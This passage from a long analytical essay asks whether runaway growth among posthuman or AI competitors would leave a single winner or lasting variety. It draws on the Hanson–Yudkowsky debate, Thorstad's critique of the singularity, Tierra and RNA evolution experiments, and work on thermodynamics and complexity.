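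Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what would widen or narrow the gap between winners and losers. Hanson published a list of factors, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them after Hanson reworded one sentence. The gap grows if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if valuable resources are easy to seize and defend. It shrinks if competitors buy from each other, since the winner's suppliers also gain, or if they can copy the best design. One factor, "niche density", bears directly on variety, because competitors may all survive if each can adapt to a different niche.

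In the growth equation, everyone competes for the same total. If the world instead contains ten separate and equally large totals, there can be ten winners, even when *p* is 2. But UberTool planned to enter and dominate most industries at once, and a niche gives no protection against a winner that can easily move into it. The number of winners therefore depends on how many niches remain separate once somebody can apply a great deal of intelligence to entering them.

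Hanson drew some comfort from history. The form of life that all known organisms belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread among many peoples and produced much less inequality between competitors. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards. Skills could leak between minds with compatible software faster than they have in any human society, but those minds could also encrypt their skills, and a single mind could do research without telling anybody. The trend toward less inequality would continue only if the leading minds kept trading with others, hiring from them, or at least failing to keep secrets from them.

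Yudkowsky added that successful competitors might divide and diverge, as a successful species gives rise to a family of related ones. New variety could then follow a contest with a single winner, provided the winner's descendants were free to change.

### Harder problems and more researchers

A more capable mind does more research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Whether the mind's improvement speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the rate at which intelligence increases as the design effort applied to it divided by the difficulty of improving it further.

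Effort and difficulty, the two parts of the fraction, can have different exponents. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, and the difficulty of finding new ideas grows as the square root of intelligence, then intelligence grows with an exponent of 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If a smarter mind also earns money and buys more hardware, effort might grow as the square of intelligence. The exponent would then be 2 − 0.5, or 1.5, even though difficulty still grows as the square root.

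*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most detailed published case that the difficulty will dominate. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude beyond it. In one model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims like this need far stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

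Thorstad's main argument compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. He argues that this decline comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

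He also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, speeding up the rest can never make the program more than ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

Bottlenecks also narrow the gap between rivals. Suppose nine tenths of a program's running time can be improved, and a leader makes that part 100 times as fast while a follower makes it only 20 times as fast. The whole program then runs about 9.2 times as fast as the original for the leader and 6.9 times for the follower, so a fivefold advantage on the improved part makes the leader only about a third faster overall. Latecomers can catch up if everyone faces the same limit.

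Thorstad's remaining evidence comes from research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that a fixed difference in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating an unchanging opponent grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The odds may be the better measure for predicting whether one competitor will displace another.

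The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the opposite view, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped create the computer although his abilities differed relatively little from an average person's. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He is right that it can't establish an exponent for the whole process. Growth that looks explosive can also stop. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to the world population trend of the time, projected an infinite population by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

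*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, responds to arguments from diminishing returns. It addresses the writer Ramez Naam rather than Thorstad, but parts of it apply to both. Naam had argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only one 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that it could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent AI. More importantly, Naam holds the resources fixed. If each step needs more computing power than the last, a capable mind can acquire more.

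The history of computer chips supports both sides of this argument. Research became eighteen times less productive, as Thorstad says, but chips kept improving at the same rate over those four decades because companies spent more and employed more people. Thorstad calls the increases in spending unsustainable, and he is probably right about human researchers, who take decades to train. A society that can copy its researchers is limited by hardware instead. It would have to build factories and power stations quickly enough to keep adding researchers as fast as the problems became harder, so the physical bottlenecks on Thorstad's list matter more here than the supply of easy ideas.

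Gwern's other main point is that a small advantage can have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. The best chess program in 2016 had a rating that implied it would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Gwern also argues that although each added neuron surely brought less than the one before, humans, with about 86 billion neurons to a cat's 760 million, came to dominate the Earth.

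These examples weaken the step from diminishing returns to small consequences, but they don't show that returns increase. A steady advantage that compounds is the case where *p* equals 1, and even then the fittest wins only if everybody is competing for the same prize. Carlsen's loss to a chess program would not affect a tennis player. Humans have driven many species to extinction, but bacteria and beetles live in ways that humans haven't taken over, and they remain extremely varied.

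Even if Thorstad is right about the speed of improvement, that doesn't settle whether variety lasts. Slow growth can end with one survivor, as in Hardin's bank, and very fast growth can leave shares unchanged if everyone grows equally fast. His argument gives the most reason to expect lasting variety where improvement gets harder only for the leader. Unlike fish, an idea remains available after somebody has found it, so a follower may copy in a month what took the leader a year to discover. The leader has to keep working on hard problems while the follower still has easy ones. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the follower has to rediscover them, but it at least knows there is something to find.

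The exponent may also change over time. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated molecules that reproduced fast enough to form a solid cluster. Only those near the surface had room to make copies, so in three dimensions the cluster grew with an exponent of two thirds. A civilisation spreading through space at a fixed speed grows the same way, because it can add territory only at its edge. If two such civilisations start far apart, expand equally fast and don't meet, a million-year head start gives the older one only about 0.3 per cent more volume after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

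Expansion through space would therefore tend to even out shares between civilisations that began in different places, but its diminishing returns would come too late to help a rival that had already lost at home. If self-improvement went through even a short period of strongly increasing returns, only one competitor might be left on Earth by the time anyone launched a ship.

### A close race

The leading AI developers are currently close together, and the lead has changed hands often. If a lead already brought strongly increasing returns, the same developer should keep it for longer. Hanson's factors plausibly explain why the developers stay close, since they can study each other's products and share many suppliers.

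Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judged in September that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A loop sustains itself when each round of improvement produces another at least as large in proportion, without needing more and more outside effort. In the growth equation, this means an exponent of 1 or more.

The closeness of the race is evidence about the present exponent, but it is little evidence of what would follow if the exponent rose. Suppose two equally efficient developers have 51 and 49 units of capability. With an exponent of one half, the gap between them shrinks in relative terms. With an exponent of 1, both can grow a thousandfold and the ratio will still be 51 to 49. With an exponent of 2, the follower grows only about 25-fold while the leader grows a thousandfold, which leaves the leader with about forty times the follower's capability.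 A close race also makes the winner harder to predict, because it could be whichever developer happened to be ahead in the week when the exponent passed 1.

The change might be gradual, and an exponent only slightly above 1 would give rivals time to copy the leader, if they still could. Developers now earn money by selling access to their models, which lets competitors test them. A developer that followed UberTool's plan would keep its best system for its own research, leaving rivals less to copy. A ranking of released models could then still show the lead changing among the systems for sale, without including the withheld system.

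## What evolving populations do in experiments

The growth equation starts with a fixed set of types, each with a fixed efficiency, and shows which ones last. In an evolving population, copying errors keep producing new types, and a new type can change what the others need to survive. Researchers have watched populations like this in computers and test tubes. Some ended up with one small, fast copier, and others with several types that depended on each other.

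The artificial-life project that Finney mentioned in 1998 was Network Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray ran on many internet-connected computers. In theory, different computers would favour different organisms, as tide pools and caves do. Instead, Finney wrote, trivial strategies took over, and at last report the project was introducing "various ad hoc rules and limitations" to get better results. This remark led Bostrom to suspect that such tuning makes people overrate complexity. Neither mentioned that Ray had already traced much of the trouble to programming errors.

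### How Tierra works

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes the original Tierra as a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. Each organism is a short program that copies itself into another part of the soup. Organisms compete for memory, which serves as living space, and for processor time, which serves as energy. The system runs them in turn. Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, it deletes organisms to make room, roughly oldest first, though those that make many errors go sooner. It also flips bits at random, so some offspring differ from their parents.

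In most machine languages, nearly every random change breaks the program, so Ray designed one in which changes are less likely to break programs. It has only 32 instructions, and its jumps use patterns instead of numbered addresses. To jump to a routine, a program gives a short pattern, and the system searches nearby memory for the matching pattern that labels the routine.

Ray wrote the first organism, which was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. It found its beginning and end, worked out its length, reserved that much memory and ran a routine that copied it there. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind comes from a single flipped bit, which turns the label on the copying routine into the label that marks the end of the organism. An organism with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long and passes on only those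 45, so its offspring have no copying routine. When one of them searches for the routine's label, the system finds it in a neighbour's code. Organisms can't write in each other's memory, but they can run each other's code, so the offspring uses its neighbour's routine to copy itself.

This parasite can't reproduce alone, but where the system favours short programs it has an advantage over its host. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach, and they die off until the hosts recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Hosts of 79 instructions later evolved some resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. Other organisms took over the parasites' processor time, so that a parasite that borrowed their copying routine copied them instead of itself. These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction and left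 a much more uniform population.

Ray also tested how parasites affected variety. He put twenty sizes of host into the soup, turned off mutation, and ran the system for 30 million instructions. Only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, fifteen host sizes survived, along with the parasite.

This supports Bänder's idea that predators restrain whatever becomes too strong. But it is one comparison, and Ray counted sizes without weighting them by how many organisms were of each size, so the weighted variety may still have been low.

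### What the settings decided

Tierra also shows how much the person who sets up a simulation can affect the outcome. One setting determines how much processor time an organism gets in each turn. If every organism gets the same amount, short programs finish copying sooner and outcompete longer ones. Under selection for small size, Ray's organisms shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and the steps needed to make a copy fell from 839 to 146.

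If processor time is proportional to an organism's length, size alone brings no advantage. In long runs with this setting, organisms stayed close to their original size for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped within another million or two to lengths of about 400 to 800 instructions. When Ray favoured large organisms, one run produced programs more than 23,000 instructions long.

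The mutation rate mattered too. The population often died out when mutations hit at least half the organisms in each generation. Programs shrank fastest at one mutation per four organisms. The most program sizes coexisted, and for the longest time, at one mutation per eight to sixteen organisms.

Bostrom was right that the simulations people remember are a poor guide to how often complexity arises, since the best runs alone give too favourable an impression. Ray later admitted in *Evolution of Complexity* that the original Tierra always settles into permanent stasis after a long period of rich adaptation, and that individual organisms generally don't become more complex. He designed his later project to find conditions in which they would.

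However, the simple outcomes also depended on the settings. Giving every program the same amount of time is no more natural than giving long programs more. Bostrom's argument is a reason to distrust a collection of complex simulations, but it doesn't show that outcomes are simple when nobody interferes.

Short programs aren't always simple. One organism that Ray examined had only 36 instructions, less than half as many as its ancestor, but its copying loop was more intricate. It copied three instructions each time round the loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use to reduce how often a program checks whether it has finished.

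### The organisms that couldn't see

In Network Tierra, an organism could have several "cells", which were parts of the same program running at the same time. Ray's starting organism had ten. Two copied the program, and the other eight gathered information about other computers so that the organism could send its offspring to the best one. This information should have been very useful, because the system slept whenever somebody was using the computer it ran on, and an organism that moved to a sleeping computer died. Ray (1998) reports that over 48 hours on a network of 148 machines, 37 per cent of the readings came from sleeping machines.

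Even so, the sensing cells kept disappearing. In test after test, organisms that sent their offspring to random computers outcompeted those that tried to choose. Ray and his colleagues changed the rules several times. They penalised requests for information, because mutants were flooding the network with them. They also occasionally wiped out all the organisms on a computer, so that only arrivals from elsewhere could repopulate it. This put organisms that ignored the network at a disadvantage. These are probably the kinds of rules that Finney had read about.

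*Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical result of this evolution. The organism had 256 cells, the most the system allowed, and all of them did nothing but copy. It used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its program, or about 3 per cent. After reproducing, it moved to another computer more or less at random.

At the end of October 1997 the team found several bugs in the sensing system. One had caused every organism to receive information about the same few machines, however many were on the network, so the organisms could not sense about 90 per cent of it. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray 1998) reports that the sensing cells survived indefinitely after the repair. Organisms kept between 4 and 32 cells of each kind instead of filling up with copying cells. Several times a gene was duplicated, with one copy active in the copying cells and the other in the sensing cells,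 and the two copies gradually diverged. Later analysis showed that the sensing cells in some organisms had split into two kinds with different tasks, giving those organisms three types of cell instead of two.

The failure and the repair together make a useful, unplanned experiment. When the senses didn't work, organisms that spent processor time on them lost to organisms without them. Once the senses provided good information, organisms that had them survived. The trivial strategies therefore won because the alternative used processor time without any benefit, not because evolution inherently produces trivial strategies. Finney wrote a year after the repair, but he was relying on web pages that, as he noted, hadn't changed for about a year.

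Bostrom could fairly reply that Ray looked for bugs because he didn't like his results, and that a researcher whose simulation is already interesting has less reason to check it. But the repair only made information available, and organisms that used it did better. It didn't reward organisms for having more kinds of cell.

The increase in complexity was also small. Blakeslee called it modest in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a newspaper report from soon after the repair. The number of cell types rose from two to three, far short of the explosion of new forms that Ray hoped for.

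### Learning to evolve

Finney thought that the ability to keep evolving has to evolve too, as systems of heredity that lose it are replaced by one that keeps it. On this explanation, a new realm would usually begin with simple winners even without bugs.

Finney noticed that artificial-life programs themselves undergo a kind of selection, since they compete for researchers' attention and computer time. Bostrom treated this selection as a source of bias, while Finney saw it as an example of how complexity might get started, because worlds that stay interesting spread at the expense of those that don't. He added that it mattered little for the simulations of his day, in which the designer usually fixed how inheritance worked.

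Ray's experience fits the first part of the argument. He compared four instruction sets for Tierra and found that two allowed a great deal of evolution and two allowed little. This means that how much a population could evolve depended on its instruction set before any competition began. But Ray supplied the instruction sets, so Tierra's organisms never had to develop their own way of evolving. He acknowledged that he didn't know which features of his original one were essential, because it had worked on the first try.

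In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a new realm. They filled several simple computing environments with random programs, none of which could copy itself, and let the programs interact and modify themselves. No outside score rewarded any behaviour. Self-copying programs still tended to appear, even without random background mutations, and increasingly complex dynamics followed. This is evidence for the more hopeful half of Finney's argument, that a realm can get past its first winners without a designer choosing what to reward.

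It leaves the other half mostly untested. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the interpreter, which determines what each instruction does, stays fixed throughout. The programs can evolve new ways of copying themselves but can't change the language they use to do it. In the mathematician Nils Barricelli's simulations from the 1950s, by contrast, the "norms" defined the rules of interaction.

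Finney thought that a posthuman society might follow the same course, with complexity arriving late if at all. But his account of early life relies on many failed attempts, after which something was always left to try again. A posthuman society might get only one attempt, because the first simple winner could take all the matter and energy within reach and copy itself without errors, leaving neither the material nor the variation for a second.

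### A virus with nothing to do

*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) describes the best-known experiment in which evolution made something simpler. The researchers worked with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. RNA is a chain-like molecule similar to DNA, and it carries this virus's genes. To reproduce in nature, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies its RNA. The researchers put the RNA in a test tube with the finished enzyme and the building blocks for new copies, to see what would happen to the molecules if they had to do nothing except multiply as fast as possible.

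The researchers let the RNA copy itself for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. They cut the copying time in stages to 5 minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying soonest were most likely to reach the next tube. After the fourth transfer, none of the RNA produced could make a working virus. By the last transfer, the molecules were only 17 per cent of their original length. They produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original molecules, and because each one was shorter, their numbers grew about 15 times as fast.

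Variety decreased too. Samples from the ninth to the thirtieth transfer contained two main sizes of molecule, but from the thirty-eighth onwards the measurements showed only one main peak. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three original genes but kept the part the enzyme recognises.

This resembles Bostrom's uploads, which replace one mental function after another with modules they buy. Once the surroundings provide something, carrying the means to make it wastes time. But another review, *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, notes that Spiegelman's molecules didn't really replicate themselves, because the enzyme did it for them. The contents of the tubes could be simple only because researchers and bacteria outside had done the complicated work. A strategy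 that filled everything within reach would have no outside supplier, so it would have to keep whatever machinery it needed.

Which RNA came to dominate also depended on what was in the tube. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying, the RNA acquired three mutations within 25 transfers and became more resistant to it. Two tubes with different contents could therefore end up with different RNAs, both very simple.

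### One molecule becomes five

More than fifty years later, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) got almost the opposite result with RNA copied by the same kind of enzyme. Their experiment, reported in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, started with a single type of RNA that carried the gene for the main part of the enzyme. The researchers supplied the machinery for turning genes into proteins, but nothing would be copied unless some of the RNA carried that gene.

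They put the mixture into tiny droplets of water in oil and let the RNA copy itself for five hours. They then diluted the droplets fivefold with new ones containing fresh ingredients, and stirred them hard so that they merged and split at random. They ran this cycle 240 times. As in Spiegelman's tubes, some molecules lost the gene for the enzyme and became shorter. Here, however, the shorter molecules became parasites, because they could multiply only by using enzyme produced by other RNA.

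By the end, the original type had given rise to five lineages, three of hosts that carried the gene and two of parasites. For most of the experiment, the host lineages' shares of the host population swung widely, sometimes from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent. After about the 190th round the swings became smaller, and each host lineage stayed above 3 per cent.

The group then took one representative of each lineage and measured which enzymes copied which RNA. The second host's enzyme copied all five RNAs. One parasite could use only that enzyme, while the other could use any host's enzyme, though less efficiently. When the researchers mixed the five representatives in a new run, the third host soon disappeared, but the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. The same four persisted when both parasites started at a hundredth of the hosts' concentration. The parasites therefore recovered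 from being rare, which is part of what Chesson's test for coexistence requires.

A computer model based on these measurements suggests that the four stayed together because each parasite held back the host that would otherwise have displaced the other. In the model, without the specialised parasite, the second host, the only one it exploits, displaces the first. Without the general parasite, the first host displaces the second, and the specialised parasite then dies out because it has lost its only source of enzyme. The researchers confirmed in the laboratory that the specialised parasite disappears if the second host is absent. They couldn't test the model's other predictions because the molecules they removed kept coming back, probably through contamination or new mutations.

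Mizuuchi and colleagues ran the experiment twice more and again saw several hosts and parasites coexist. Both runs started from the mixture that the main experiment had produced after about 75 rounds, not from the original molecule, so they are weaker confirmation than they appear. A later study of the same system, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, simulated small groups of hosts and parasites. In the simulations, a host and a parasite could last together under a wider range of conditions than two hosts could, and two hosts with one parasite did better than three hosts or one host with two parasites.

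Several types can also survive together without having different strategies. In an experiment by Gerald Joyce and Tracey Lincoln, various RNA enzymes that copied each other competed for the same ingredients, and new combinations of their parts took over. Scientific American reported that a copying error in any one of the three most successful combinations produced one of the other two. Errors alone could therefore keep all three present, and the three types should probably count as one strategy.

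### Programs that fight

Unlike parasites, which need their hosts, many competitors would be better off without their rivals. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of competition in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write small programs, called warriors, that run in the same memory and try to make each other crash, and the last one running wins.

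The researchers used a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text and computer code, to write and modify warriors. In the first round, they evolved a program to beat one opponent. In each later round, they evolved a new program to beat all the previous winners together. They tested these programs against 294 warriors written by people.

Programs evolved for a single round were specialists. Between them they could defeat or draw with 283 of the human-written warriors, but any one of them could defeat only about 28 per cent. As the rounds continued, the programs became better against opponents they had never met, and their behaviour became more alike, even across separate runs. Competition seemed to push them all towards one general-purpose way of fighting.

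This is good evidence that an arms race can reduce variety. But Kumar and colleagues chose rules that favoured generalists, since every new program had to beat all its predecessors, and only one winner from each round joined the list. The set of opponents also changed proportionally less with each round, because the latest winner was one of two opponents in the second round but one of twenty in the twentieth. An organism in Tierra, by contrast, only has to reproduce among its present neighbours, and it may depend on some of them.

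Within each round, the researchers had to protect variety, so they sorted programs by how much memory they covered and how many processes they started, and let each program compete only with others in its category. Without such protection, a search of this kind can get stuck on an early success and discard weak programs that might have led to something better. The researchers therefore largely created the variety within each round, but they did not directly seek the similarity that emerged between runs.

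### Why some populations stay varied

The strongest pressure towards simplicity in these experiments came from rewarding fast copying and nothing else. Under that pressure, Spiegelman's RNA and Ray's shrinking programs both lost everything that slowed them down. Network Tierra suggests that a reward for speed isn't enough by itself to make organisms simple. Its organisms also gained by copying faster, but they kept their sensing cells as long as these helped their offspring survive. An ability lasts if it adds more to reproduction than it takes away. A posthuman society that rewarded fast copying could therefore keep science, planning and trade, but it might lose music if music contributed too little to reproduction.

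Hardin's principle suggests that a population can have only as many types as there are different resources to live on. The RNA experiments show that it's hard to count resources in advance. All five lineages used the same building blocks, so counting only raw materials would have predicted one survivor, but the enzyme that hosts produced became a resource for others. Ray saw the same thing in Tierra, where the physical surroundings were almost uniform and much of the evolution consisted of organisms finding ways to exploit each other. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes a simulated system in which each type of RNA helps make the building blocks that all the types need. None can do without the others, and the community resists parasites that contribute nothing.

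Differences between places can also support variety, but only if organisms can respond to them. Network Tierra's computers differed from each other as much before the repair as after it, but those differences did not help preserve the sensing cells while the organisms were blind.

Separation also protects producers from parasites, which use what others make and contribute nothing. In a single well-mixed tube, parasites can use the hosts' enzyme until too few hosts remain to make more. In Mizuuchi's droplets, a parasite can't multiply without a host nearby, while hosts in other droplets keep multiplying. *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II* reports that models of interacting RNA maintain complexity only with selection among groups as well as among individuals. The groups can be enclosed compartments or patterns that form in open space. Distance would separate posthumans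 living light years apart, but minds that shared one computer network would be separated only if somebody kept parts of the network apart.

Parasites did the most to increase variety in both Tierra and the droplets. Mizuuchi and colleagues think that the struggle between hosts and parasites, rather than varied resources or separate habitats, may explain why several hosts lasted in their experiment. This works only if no host resists every parasite. In the droplets, the first host was relatively resistant to one parasite and the second host to the other, so neither could escape both. Tierra's hyper-parasites defended themselves well enough to eliminate the parasites, and the population became more uniform. Bänder's checks and balances can therefore fail if the dominant strategy develops a complete defence.

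### Populations that choose their own rules

In each of these experiments, someone outside the population set the conditions. Spiegelman's group gave the RNA five minutes to replicate, and Ray decided how much processor time a long program would get. The molecules and programs could affect each other, but they couldn't change these limits.

If posthumans saw that a race to copy fastest was destroying things they valued, they could try to agree on limits. They could keep an ability they didn't currently need if they expected to need it later, whereas Spiegelman's RNA lost the genes for its coat and had no way to anticipate leaving the tube. But posthumans could also make their society less varied. A capable society would probably try to get rid of parasites such as computer viruses, frauds and thieves. If it succeeded, it might also remove what had kept its most common way of life from spreading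 further.

Posthumans might be able to stop evolving. Tierra's organisms changed because the system kept flipping bits in their code, and RNA changes because the enzyme that copies it makes mistakes. An upload or a machine could compare every copy with the original and correct any difference, leaving almost no accidental variation. Competition could still make some types more common than others, but new types would appear only if somebody decided to make them. If a single mind founded the society and wanted nothing new, all its descendants could remain the same for as long as the checking worked.

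## Whether complexity grows by default

Curt Adams, another member of the mailing list, expected complexity on thermodynamic grounds, regardless of who wins a competition. On 22 November 1998 Finney quoted him as writing, "Complexity is thermodynamically favorable - it's simplicity that's hard." Adams also wondered whether trivial strategies took over in artificial life because its designers usually ignored thermodynamics, one of the biggest drives to complexity. In Network Tierra, though, sensing cells survived once Ray's team had fixed the bugs, without anyone adding thermodynamics, so Adams's explanation isn't needed there. But if his general claim is right, anyone who predicts a simple posthuman society has to explain what would keep it simple.

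### What thermodynamics favours

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, tends to increase. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing look the same from outside. Suppose a cup has 100 cells, half filled with coffee and half with cream. There are about 10^29 ways to arrange them, and only one has all the cream in the top half. Nearly all the others look like a fairly even mixture. If neighbouring cells keep swapping places at random, the cup will end up mixed because there are so many more mixed arrangements.

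A description that lists the contents of every cell must be much longer for a mixed cup than for a separated one. Adams's claim is therefore true of Kolmogorov complexity but not of structure. A description that ignores individual cells can be just two words, "evenly mixed", so in that sense thermodynamics eventually leads to a simple state.

### Why parts drift apart

Biology offers a better defence of Adams's remark that simplicity is hard. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a "zero-force evolutionary law", under which diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is heredity with variation, unless selection or something else opposes the increase. By complexity they meant how many kinds of parts a thing has, or how much its parts differ. They compared this to a new picket fence. The pickets start out identical,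 but one loses some paint, another cracks, and after enough separate accidents no two are alike unless someone keeps repairing them.

Suppose the parts of an organism start out the same size, and each grows or shrinks by one unit at random in every generation, independently of the others. After 100 generations, a typical part is about 10 units larger or smaller than it was at the start, and after 10,000 generations, about 100 units. The parts therefore also come to differ in size from each other.

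Posthuman colonies that rarely communicated might likewise drift apart, even if none of them valued variety. But selection can easily overcome such drift, as in Hanson's race for the stars, where it removes slower colonists from the frontier. Under the zero-force law, differences also count as complexity whether or not they are useful, so a neglected fence becomes more complex as it falls apart.

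Minds that check their copies could also prevent almost all accidental drift without using much storage. Suppose each stored binary digit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. If a mind keeps five independent copies and corrects each digit to match the majority, the chance that a given digit is wrong after a check is about one in 10^17. Such minds might still change by learning from different experiences, and stopping that would require controlling what they learned or repeatedly restoring them to an earlier state.

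The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that complex animals could have evolved without any general push towards complexity. In *Full House* (1996), he imagined a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunk is equally likely to step towards either side, but he can't walk through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Life similarly began almost as simple as a living thing can be, so its descendants could become much more complex but hardly any simpler.

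Suppose a thousand lineages start at this minimum, and each moves one step up or down at random in every period without ever going below it. After 100 periods, a typical lineage is about seven steps above the minimum, while the most complex is more than thirty above it. The highest complexity reached keeps rising, but more lineages are near the minimum than anywhere else. Gould stressed that most living things are still bacteria. The physicist Sean Carroll likewise says that nothing in Darwinian evolution directs species towards complexity. A species that moves underground may lose its sight, because maintaining eyes takes resources it could use elsewhere.

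A posthuman society would start far above the minimum complexity, so its parts could become either simpler or more complex. If Gould's explanation is complete, the most complex parts would probably become more complex, but the average would stay about the same until some parts reached the minimum. If McShea and Brandon are right, the average should rise as well, at least when nothing opposes it. Neither argument covers what happens when something does oppose it, and much of the disagreement about posthumans is over how strong that opposition would be.

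### Cream in coffee

Adams treated thermodynamics as a force for complexity, but it might produce complexity only for a while. At a conference in 2011, Carroll asked why complexity seems to rise and then fall while entropy only rises. His example was a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is simple before the liquids mix and after, but during mixing it contains swirls and tendrils that would take a long time to describe. The universe may follow the same course, from a smooth, hot beginning, through a period with galaxies and brains, to cold, thinly spread particles.

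The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an answer in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* (2011). He thought it was easy to explain why complexity is low at the beginning and end. Entropy limits how complex a state can be, so a state with almost no entropy must be simple, and a fully mixed state is simple because it has no features left. Neither reason applies in the middle, where complexity could become large. Establishing whether it does, and how large it becomes, is much harder.

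Aaronson also needed a measure that could rise over time. Anything that develops by fixed rules from a simple start always has a short description, because a program can reproduce it from the start, the rules and the number of steps, and even a trillion steps takes only about 40 binary digits to write down. He therefore counted only programs that run quickly, which excludes those that replay a long history. He defined a state as complex if the shortest fast program that produces typical examples of its kind is long. He conjectured that this length would start small, become large and then shrink, but he did not know how to prove it.

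Carroll said it was far from clear how much complexity rises. If cream spread through coffee perfectly smoothly, the cup would stay simple throughout. He got the tendrils in his picture by poking the coffee with a spoon. He also relayed a suggestion from Raissa D'Souza, who studies networks, that complexity might grow, crash and grow again. If so, a fall in complexity need not mean that the final decline has begun.

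To test the idea, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated a cup on a square grid, starting with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the version they called interacting, each cell held a single particle, and at every step the program swapped one coffee particle with a neighbouring cream particle. In the other version, the cream particles wandered independently and any number could share a cell.

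The researchers then blurred the picture by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it. They labeled each average as mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program, and used the size of the compressed file as their estimate of complexity. Random speckles disappear in the blur, while a large tendril survives and makes the file bigger. They also compressed the original picture to estimate its entropy.

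Entropy rose in both versions, and complexity rose and then fell, as they had hoped. But they suspected that some of the complexity came from their own method. Where a smooth blend of coffee and cream crosses the line between two categories, tiny fluctuations push cells across it and produce a ragged border that takes many digits to record. They tried seven categories instead of three, and let each cell move up or down by one category if this made the file smaller. The rise in complexity then disappeared for independent particles but remained for interacting ones.

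A few days after the paper appeared online, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error, which Aaronson explained in an update to the blog post announcing the paper. A theorem from 2009 implies that the interacting cup never becomes complex either. The remaining rise probably came from ragged borders that the correction had failed to remove. Aaronson thought the general idea and the method of measurement were still sound, but that he and his colleagues had chosen a bad example. Particles that bump into each other at random but are otherwise independent don't produce much structure as they mix.

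He expected a corrected version within a few months. One idea was to simulate a tendril of cream whose tip wanders through the coffee and leaves a trail, because it might be possible to prove that such a system becomes complex. About ten years after the original paper, Carroll said on his podcast that they were still working on the corrected version and hadn't published it. Without a corrected result, the experiment doesn't support a rise in complexity.

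In the comments on the 2014 post, Carroll and Aaronson discussed a more promising example, the Ising model of a magnet. Its atoms all point the same way at low temperatures and in random directions at high temperatures. At one temperature in between, they form patches of every size, many of which would survive blurring. This resembles the "critical state" that Sandberg hoped for, but it doesn't show that a society would reach such a state or stay there, because someone has to set the magnet's temperature.

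How complex a blurred picture looks also depends on how much it is blurred. Ten thousand cultures that all collected starlight in the same way might differ enormously, but a picture that averaged each galaxy into a single point would show none of these differences. A universe could therefore look simple by this measure and still contain many strategies.

### A society with a sun

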